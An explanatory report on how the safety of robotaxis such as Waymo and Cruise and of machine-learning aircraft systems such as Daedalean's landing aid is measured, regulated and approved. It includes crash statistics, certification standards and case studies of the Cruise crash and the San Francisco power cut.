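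Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, mainly mapped city streets in places with little snow. Comparing them with human drivers in the same districts is fairer, but the results cannot be extended to rural roads or icy cities. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. About 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison may favor human drivers.

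The hub leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. The problems that led California to bar Waymo's cars from freeways therefore don't affect these statistics, and an 82% reduction on city streets is weak evidence of how safe the cars are at 65 mph.

Waymo's vehicles are newer than the average car, which could account for part of the reduction, an effect Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Swiss Re's second study tested this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reduction was 86% instead of 88% for property claims and 90% instead of 92% for injury claims, so the age of the vehicles explains little of the difference. Nobody has a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no records show how many miles they drive. Whether it is enough to beat the average driver is a separate question.

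Many Waymos are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Jang found that empty vehicles explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often crashes led to an injury. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This suggests that empty cars make the injury reduction look larger than it is but don't account for all of it.

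Empty trips also add traffic, but at 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries increased.

Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that does not lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving between cones into a closed lane. The hub also excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash is not included in Waymo's total or its rate. Police data for human drivers have the same gap, but the comparison would still favour driverless cars unfairly if they cause such crashes more often. Measuring these risks would require operators to publish data on traffic violations, near misses and sudden braking as well as collisions.

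### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

A crash count is hard to interpret without mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, between 2021 and 2024. Ten crashes would be more than twice the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven 1 million miles, but a lower rate than Waymo's if they had driven 10 million. Nearly all the crashes also happened with a supervising driver on board, so they show little about how Zoox's cars perform without one.

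Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the period that both IIHS and Jang used for their comparisons with human drivers. The company publishes the distance between crashes for customers' cars using Full Self-Driving, but a person supervises that system and can prevent crashes, so the figures don't show how often the software would crash on its own.

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where NHTSA's reporting order does not apply. None of these comparisons includes their crashes in China. A company's own total of crashes or miles would not be enough to rank it, because a fair comparison also needs a shared definition of a crash and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets.

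Cruise is the only other company with an early comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, based on about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, so the result applies to software that no longer carries passengers.

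Even the American reports are hard to compare between companies. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who searched only for "none" in Jang's main sample would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a misleading measure of how severe a crash was, because a company may tow a driverless car that has only a damaged sensor. In Jang's full set of reports, only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle did in 159.

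Companies also black out some or all of the text in their crash descriptions. And in June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash, so a company's count could fall even if its cars drove no better. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for every American operator, though they would still have to allow for differences between the streets each one serves.

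## How do regulators approve these systems?

Aviation authorities must examine and approve a new aircraft design before it can carry paying passengers, while American car regulators mostly correct faults after cars are in use. No federal agency had to approve Waymo's driving software before its cars drove without a human driver, and they covered millions of miles this way before anyone could calculate a reliable injury rate. European regulators also approve cars in advance, but in less detail than aircraft.

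| | Cars in the United States | Cars in the EU | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the design meets the rules | The manufacturer | A national approval authority | The aviation authority |
| What the maker needs before sale | Its own certification | Type approval | A type certificate |
| What happens if a fault appears later | An investigation and a recall | A recall, or loss of the approval | A mandatory repair order, which can ground the aircraft |

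### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American carmakers themselves certify that each vehicle meets federal standards, which cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA buys and tests some cars after they go on sale. None of the standards includes a driving test for software, so a company can install a driverless system in an otherwise ordinary car without showing NHTSA a safety case. A company that wants to leave out required equipment, such as mirrors, needs an exemption, which usually covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

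A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must report it and repair it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. This procedure lets companies introduce new technology quickly, and a software fix can reach a whole fleet within days. But the evidence of a defect usually comes from public roads, so other road users bear some of the risk.

Approval before launch would not necessarily have prevented Waymo's school bus violations, because a software update introduced the fault years after the service began. A regulator would have had to examine each update, or check how the company tests its updates, to catch the fault.

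### State permits

American states license drivers and control how people use the roads, so they decide whether a car may operate with nobody at the wheel. Their requirements differ widely.

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. To get a public-use permit, a company must state the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, called its operational design domain (ODD), certify that the car cannot drive itself outside those conditions, and describe its tests. To charge passengers, it needs another permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can restrict or suspend its permits at short notice, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, a state law that took effect in July lets police send the manufacturer a notice when the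 car breaks a traffic law.

Texas required no state permit until 2026, when a law passed in 2025 began requiring commercial driverless operators to apply for authorisation. Each company certifies that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure, and gives the state a plan for police and firefighters. Arizona also relies mainly on companies' own statements. The same robotaxi software can therefore face close scrutiny in San Francisco and much less in Phoenix.

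### European type approval and the UN's audits

In the EU, a manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national authority, such as Germany's KBA or the Dutch RDW. The authority or a testing organisation it appoints examines the documents and tests sample vehicles. Once one country approves the type, the other member states have to accept it. The manufacturer must also show that later vehicles match the approved design.

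The EU's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles applies type approval to driving software. It also contains an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours. When the rule took effect, a manufacturer could sell at most 1,500 vehicles of each approved type a year. Type approval alone does not let a company run a taxi service wherever it likes. In Germany, for example, state authorities also have to approve the area where a driverless vehicle will operate.

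The UN regulation that could take effect in January 2027 adds two kinds of audit to the tests on tracks and roads. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management, including how it finds hazards, controls software changes and responds to incidents, and also examines the safety case for the vehicle. The manufacturer also has to monitor its vehicles in service and report serious incidents.

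The company audit could help with faults introduced by later updates. An auditor could have asked how Waymo retests its cars' response to stopped school buses whenever it changes its prediction software. But a company can have good procedures on paper and still miss a dangerous case.

Countries that apply the UN regulation will recognise one another's approvals. The United States does not take part in the agreement behind the regulation. The UN has also drafted a parallel text for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Britain is introducing an authorisation scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a named company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives.

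### How aircraft equipment gets approved

A company that wants to add a landing aid to an existing aeroplane applies for a supplemental type certificate, an approval for a change to a certified design. The company and the aviation authority agree on which rules apply and what evidence will show that the equipment meets them. Authorities typically audit airborne software up to four times, covering the plans, the development work, the tests and the final results.

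Engineers give software one of five assurance levels, according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to:

| Assurance level | Worst failure condition |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic |
| B | Hazardous |
| C | Major |
| D | Minor |
| E | No effect on safety |

The letters run in the opposite direction from those in ISO 26262, the car standard, where D is the most demanding.

Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace code to requirements. They cannot do this for a neural network's weights, so EASA relies on learning assurance. Under EASA's definition, quoted in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the developer must show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements, work on new data and tolerate disturbances.

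### Why the process is drawn as a W

Aviation engineers draw ordinary development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the aircraft. Each test checks a requirement at the same height on the left.

A neural network needs two passes through the V-shaped development process. In the first V, the developer turns requirements into data, trains the network and checks the result on a development computer. In the second, engineers rebuild the trained network on the aircraft's hardware and check it again. Together, the two Vs form a W, with the check on the trained network at the middle peak.

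The first check is necessary because even a perfect copy of a badly trained network keeps its faults. The second is necessary because a network that performs well in the laboratory can behave differently after engineers compress it for a smaller computer.

### The landing aid's function and limits

The Swiss company Daedalean developed the W-shaped process with EASA, then tried it with the FAA on a camera-based landing aid between September 2020 and September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes each step. Daedalean employees wrote it, and it is not FAA policy.

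The landing aid calculates how far a light aircraft has strayed from the correct approach path, without using satellite navigation or equipment on the ground. One network finds runways in a 12-megapixel image. A second takes a small crop of the chosen runway and estimates where the runway's edges and threshold lie. Conventional software combines this geometry with the runway's known width to calculate the aircraft's position, then smooths the result over time.

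The team considered two uses: advice to a pilot and input to an autopilot with no pilot on board. The networks are the same in both, but a wrong position estimate is more dangerous when no pilot can look out of the window and reject it. The approval therefore has to cover the stated use as well as the software.

The ODD sets precise limits:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
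| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Angle of the approach | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 5° |
| Visibility | At least 4 km |
| Sun | More than 5° above the horizon |
| Runway | Hard surface, with visible markings |

The guidance stops about 550 metres before the runway, so the pilot or another system has to complete the landing.

Engineers then divide the requirements between ordinary software and the network. For example, the software must run the second network in less than 5 milliseconds, and engineers can test this in the usual way. The network must find a runway in any image whose brightness, contrast and sharpness fall within stated ranges. The data team also uses these ranges to decide which images to collect.

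### From flights to training data

Daedalean gathered more than 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States and added over 30,000 synthetic ones. Trained staff marked the runway in each real image by hand, which took about 20 seconds per image and more than 1,100 hours in total.

One team labelled the images and another inspected a random sample from each batch. The inspectors could accept or reject a batch but not correct it. Correcting only the mistakes in the sample would leave similar mistakes in the images nobody had inspected.

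Every recording, label file, dataset and trained network went into a store that allowed no changes or deletions. Each item had a digital fingerprint and a list of the items used to produce it, so an auditor could trace a network back to the flights it was trained on. This partly substitutes for tracing code to a requirement, because it shows where the network's behaviour came from, though not what any individual weight does.

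### Checks on generalisation and robustness

A network generalises if it works about as well on new images as on those in the developer's tests. For a fixed network, a standard statistical result gives a margin of error:

ε = √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent test images. The network's true error rate is within ε of the measured rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 2,000 images and δ at 0.05, ε is 3 percentage points.

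Images from the same approach are not independent. The camera took six images a second and an approach lasted about 90 seconds, so 2,000 images could come from as few as four approaches. If each approach counted as only one independent example, the margin would be 68 points, too wide to be useful. The real margin would lie between that and the margin for 2,000 independent images. The team measured how long errors persisted from one image to the next.

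To test how well the networks handled unfamiliar images, Daedalean used several validation sets of about 2,000 images each. The easiest set contained real images taken a fraction of a second before or after training images, so good results on it would be little evidence of how the networks would perform at a new airport. Other sets contained whole approaches that the team had kept out of training, and the hardest contained runways that were not in the training data.

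To test robustness, the team blurred small squares of the runway image and measured how much the network's estimate changed. If blurring a patch of grass changes the estimate more than blurring the edge of the runway, the network may have learned to rely on the scenery.

Developers use validation results to choose between networks, so the process also requires a separate test set not used for that choice. Daedalean skipped this step because the system was still at the design stage and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. The project therefore showed how a developer could carry out most of the process, but it did not produce all the evidence an approval would need.

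On 31 March 2021, FAA researchers watched the system make about 20 approaches on two flights in Florida. Some of the runways were in the training data and others were new. The researchers judged that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Twenty approaches are far too few to estimate how often rare failures occur.

### Moving the network to flight hardware

Developers usually train networks on graphics processors, while an aircraft may use a specialised chip with less memory and lower numerical precision. A signed 8-bit whole number can only hold values from −128 to 127, so engineers must decide how to handle results outside that range. Even adding a long list of numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the answer.

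Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to check that these differences stay harmless. Engineers first write an exact description of the trained network that does not depend on the training software. They build the flight version from it, then compare the outputs of the two versions. For the worst error on a set of test images:

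error on the aircraft ≤ error in the laboratory + largest difference between the versions

Suppose the landing aid must locate the runway's centre line to within 5 metres, and the trained network's worst error on a set of images is 4.6 metres. The flight version meets the requirement on those images if its output always stays within 0.4 metres of the original network's. Engineers then don't have to repeat every check, and they have a reason to train a network that beats its requirement. In tests on several industrial networks, Valot and colleagues found that lower-precision versions could still meet the original requirements.

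### Has Daedalean's traffic detector been certified?

PilotEye was to be Daedalean's first product for sale. It uses a camera and neural networks to warn pilots of other aircraft, including gliders with no transponder. Daedalean's American partner, Avidyne, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, and EASA assessed the product at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*.

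The expected approval date for PilotEye kept moving. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported hopes of approval by early 2025. The American pilots' association, AOPA, later reported in *Daedalean PilotEye* that the product had passed two of its four software audits, with the third starting in summer 2025. No safety-critical AI had yet received civil aviation approval anywhere.

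There is no public sign that PilotEye has gained approval since. The drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025, and AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that Destinus would prioritize uncrewed aircraft. Destinus completed the purchase in January 2026 and said that Daedalean's civil aviation work would continue (Destinus, 2026).

Five years after applying, Daedalean, which helped design Europe's process, has not publicly completed it. This suggests that a second applicant should not plan on a quick approval, though it does not prove the process unworkable. Regulators were still writing their expectations while Daedalean tried to meet them, and a change of owner can alter a company's priorities.

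### How the EU AI Act reaches cars and aircraft

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Most of these apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Act amends existing vehicle and aviation laws so that EU authorities must take its requirements into account when they write new rules. A developer therefore deals with the usual vehicle or aviation authority and does not need a separate AI certificate.

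Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and other articles do the same for vehicle type approval. The wording "take into account" lets regulators adapt the requirements. They will need to do this for human oversight, for example, which has to mean something different in a cockpit than in an aircraft that flies with nobody monitoring it.

### Europe's aviation proposals

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. It intends the rules to support AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 names, and to be extendable to other areas later. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people (Level 1 on EASA's scale) or work with them (Level 2).

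The public comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the agency's guidance to Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be far away or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. A concept paper is guidance, so it does not by itself authorize anyone to fly an autonomous aircraft.

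Until the rules are final, EASA can approve early projects by setting special conditions for each. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency initially accepts only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and accepts none at assurance levels A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. These limits would allow a landing aid that advises a pilot, if its failures were classed as major or less severe, but would exclude one whose errors could crash an aircraft with no pilot.

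### ED-324, the joint standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the technical detail. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International has been developing a standard for machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. If EASA and the FAA both accept it, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software, a developer could prepare one set of evidence for both regulators.

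SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Developers apply the new standard to this constituent and existing standards to the rest of the aircraft. The first edition is limited to networks that do not learn in service and to level C or below. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but not cybersecurity or human factors.

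The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in early December 2026 EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027. Another delay to the standard would make it harder for EASA to use it in its new rules, a risk that Bezzecchi and colleagues say already worried the agency.

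### The American preference for individual cases

The FAA wants to learn from real applications before it writes general rules. When existing rules don't settle a question, it can use an issue paper, a document that records the problem and how the applicant will show compliance. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and plans to approve learned systems first.

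Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser shows how this works. It was originally a conventional program that needed a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The pilot can ignore its advice, which put it at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper.

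The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the existing American procedure. It is much weaker evidence that the procedure could work for a landing system. Engineers can compare the altitude network with the program it replaced, but they have no such reference for camera images.

The FAA also worries that ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It expects applicants to set requirements for properties they can measure, such as:

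- how closely the output matches the right answer
- what the network does outside its ODD
- how large an error to expect on new data
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The concern is reasonable, because a company could follow every step of a process and still produce a network that fails on wet runways. But product tests can miss the same failure. If the test images contain no wet runways, the results will look good, and only a check on how the company chose its data would expose the gap.

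Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want the two authorities to accept each other's findings. They warn that separate requirements would force companies to repeat work and might make some safety improvements too expensive. A single process would benefit their employers, but it would also help small developers that could not afford to go through two.

### Overarching properties

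DO-178C lists many specific objectives, some of which make little sense for a neural network. The FAA and NASA are considering a more general alternative, under which a developer argues that its product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the stated requirements describe what the users and the aircraft need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the requirements state, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
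- **Innocuity:** anything the product does beyond its requirements causes no unacceptable harm.

Paul and colleagues applied the properties of intent, correctness and innocuity to their hypothetical system for keeping an aircraft on the runway's centre line. To establish intent, engineers have to show that the requirements cover conditions such as crosswinds and worn markings. To establish correctness, they need evidence that the position estimates are accurate enough in those conditions. Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network, because engineers cannot list everything it has learned. For example, if the camera image shows only grass, the network may still output a position with high confidence, so another part of the system has to stop the autopilot from following it.

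The team had earlier tried the approach on a level D function. It assigned the runway system level A, the most demanding, to see whether the arguments would still work when a failure could be catastrophic. The team found the results promising but called for more work on whether the method is robust and practical. Level A is well beyond the limits of ED-324's first edition, so this research addresses a gap that the new standard will leave. Because the approach is flexible, two assessors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing, and a fixed list of objectives leaves less room for such disputes.

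Another FAA research project, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), examined run-time monitors and plans for handling failures. It still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI, which suggests its researchers did not consider monitors sufficient.

### Merlin and Reliable Robotics

Two American companies are trying to certify systems that could fly an existing aeroplane from take-off to landing. Neither appears to have received approval yet.

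Merlin is seeking a supplemental type certificate for its Merlin Pilot system from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority. The FAA would then have to validate that approval before American operators could use the system. Working first with a smaller authority may give a new company more of the regulator's attention.

Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo and passenger aircraft. It applied directly to the FAA, which accepted its certification plan in 2023. The plan can rely on existing rules without special conditions largely because the company's navigation and autopilot systems use conventional automation. Approval would be a major step for autonomous flight, but it would not show that a regulator can certify a component built with machine learning.

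An automated aircraft also needs a way to avoid other aircraft when there is no pilot to look for them. Between September 2024 and September 2025, Reliable Robotics worked under an FAA contract on a system that detects nearby aircraft from the ground, using a Virginia Tech test site. A ground-based system can use larger sensors than an aeroplane can carry, but it protects the aircraft only where the sensors have coverage and the radio link works.

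## When should a service be launched, expanded or paused?

A permit lets a company operate, but the company still chooses when to launch, how fast to grow, how many staff to employ and when to stop. Waiting gives the company time to find faults, but it also delays the benefits and costs money.

### The case for launching early

In 2017, Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled American road deaths under different launch dates. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios:

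| | Launch early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Launch year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, launching early saved more lives in the long term, and in most it also saved more in the near term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the same finding for the case where regulators would otherwise wait only until the cars are 75% safer.

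A much simpler model gives a similar result:

lives saved each year = D × s × r

Here D is the number of road deaths a year without driverless cars, s is the share of miles they drive, and r is how much safer they are than people. Let D stay at 40,000. With an early launch, s rises steadily to 80% over 40 years, and r rises from 10% to 90% over the first 15. With a 20-year wait, r starts at 90% and s reaches 80% in 30 years. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

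| Policy and assumption | Lives saved over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Launch now at 10% safer | 840,000 |
| Wait 20 years for cars that are 90% safer | 430,000 |
| Launch now, but the cars are really 10% more dangerous at first | 830,000 |
| Launch now at 10% more dangerous, and the cars never improve | 96,000 lost |
| Launch now, but a backlash keeps the cars off the road until year 25 | 230,000 |
| Wait 7.5 years for cars that are 50% safer, with improvement from testing alone and adoption in 30 years | 790,000 |

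RAND's totals are higher partly because it assumed that travel, and therefore deaths, would grow.

### Testing the early-launch argument

A mistake about safety at launch barely changes total deaths, because few people own the cars in the early years. Cars that started out 10% more dangerous than human drivers would cause about 30 extra deaths in the first 18 months. The harm becomes large only if the cars fail to improve and nobody withdraws them. The argument therefore depends on measuring safety after launch and being able to withdraw the cars. It also leaves out who bears the early risk, which Koopman and Widen consider as important as the total.

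Public trust matters more, because losing it could lead to a ban. In the simple model, a ban that lasted beyond about year 15 would make early launch worse than waiting. If early launch led either to success or to a ban until year 25, waiting would save more lives on average only if the chance of a ban exceeded about 66%. Kalra accepted that a backlash could halt the industry and thought the right launch point was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

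RAND also assumed that cars improve faster when more people use them. Waymo's record only partly supports this. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark after 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year, so a small fleet was enough for a large improvement. But Waymo discovered after its cars were in service that they had problems with school buses, flooded roads and police traffic breaks. Wide use helps most with rare situations like these, if the company looks for them and fixes the problems it finds.

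The last row of the table shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. If testing alone improves the cars, and people adopt safer cars more quickly, a moderate delay leads to about 50,000 additional deaths over 50 years instead of 400,000. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse co-founded the driverless vehicle company Nuro, and said this did not influence the research.

Companies typically decide whether to start service in a city this month or after another round of tests, and rarely whether to launch now or wait 20 years. A short delay in one city leads to far fewer deaths than a national ban, and it may prevent a crash that would bring about such a ban.

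### How Waymo decides

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company reviews its cars' readiness before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, describe the 12 criteria for these reviews in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025).

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
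|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the hardware, the driving and the operation of the service |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each requirement, and the risk from any it has not passed |
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
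| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, drives too slowly or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | How often it breaks traffic rules, with targets for the most important ones |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
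| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often staff still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can find new dangers in service and trigger a response |

For collision avoidance, Waymo's reference is a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road, not the average driver.

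The owner of each method writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board then makes the decision. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the board consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. The board also approves the targets before the review begins, which makes them harder to relax once the results are in.

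The board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. Suppose a release has an unknown fault that causes one serious crash every 5 million miles. With a cap of 500,000 miles, the expected number of such crashes is 0.1. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week without a cap would have one about every nine days.

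After launch, on-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a release or restricted cars already in service, although no criterion automatically overrides the others. These decisions depend on a judgement about how severe and widespread the danger could be.

In California, a service needs approval from state regulators as well as the board. After the DMV approved a wider operating domain for Waymo in November 2025, the company also sought the state Public Utilities Commission's approval for an updated passenger safety plan.

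Outsiders can read Waymo's published criteria but cannot check its decisions, because the company has not published the full set of targets or the results. When a board weighs 12 criteria together, strong results on some can hide a weak result on another. The staff who review the process are independent of those who run it, but they also work for Waymo.

The process has missed important faults. If Waymo followed it for the August 2025 release, the review missed the change that made cars pass stopped school buses. In November 2026, California imposed its freeway ban a week before Waymo's own nationwide pause.

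### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco in 2023. On 10 August, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed and kept operating with the smaller fleet.

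On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still ran over her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was badly injured but survived. The human driver fled.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired for Cruise's internal investigation, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact but extremely dangerous with a person under the car. The car also lost track of the woman, even though part of her legs was still visible in a camera's view. It stopped for the second time only because a wheel was spinning abnormally, which the software classified as a mechanical fault.

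A safer rule would have kept the car still after any possible contact with a person until someone had checked, though it would also have led to more blocked lanes after harmless bumps. Cruise made a similar change when it recalled 950 vehicles in November. It estimated that, without the update, a comparable crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, so even someone carefully counting its past crashes could easily have missed the danger.

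Cruise's account of the crash did further damage. The next day, Cruise staff who knew about the dragging met city, state and federal officials but did not mention it. They intended to let a video show the whole event, but connection problems interrupted it in several meetings. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

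The consequences followed over 14 months:

- On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.
- In November, chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned. In December, Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.
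- In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.
- Later in 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.
- In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

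The crash was only one cause of Cruise's failure. The company was already losing billions of dollars, the suspension removed its main market, and its incomplete disclosure made regulators less willing to trust its evidence. A company that fully reports a bad crash may still have to pause, but it has a better chance of persuading a regulator that it has fixed the fault.

California suspended one company, while Waymo kept its permits and went on expanding. This suggests that the backlash RAND was concerned about is less likely to lead to a lasting ban on the whole industry than the simple model's worst case assumes. But a crash that killed several people might have had wider effects.

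### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis save the cost of a driver but still need staff. In November 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said remote staff assisted its cars 2% to 4% of the time.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* states that the company's cars need no remote assistance for anything urgent or critical to safety. This protects a car if the connection fails, but a wrong answer from a remote agent can still be dangerous, as when one told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. A slow answer can also leave a car blocking the road.

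On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

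A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars shows how this can happen. Normally, each car asks for help after every 16 minutes of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. About 30 assistants are busy at any time, so a staff of 50 leaves about 20 free. If a power cut makes each car ask after every 3 minutes of driving, the 50 assistants can answer 100 requests a minute, which keeps only 300 cars moving. Another 50 cars are getting help, and the other 650 are waiting, for an average of 6.5 minutes each.

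To avoid a queue, the company would need at least 143 assistants. If each costs $30 an hour, the extra 93 would cost about $24 million a year, or $67 per car per day. They would usually have nothing to do. The company could instead train other staff to help in emergencies, or take cars off the road as soon as the queue starts to grow.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests for human confirmation. It said these checks dated from its early, cautious deployment. It also said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The change should prevent some jams, but it removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may also be confused. The company's review criteria already included improper stops and stranded cars. Meeting a target based on average conditions is little evidence that the service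 can cope on a day when the whole fleet needs help.

### One pilot at the controls in cruise

European rules require two pilots at the controls of any passenger jet, according to EASA. Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of extra pilots.

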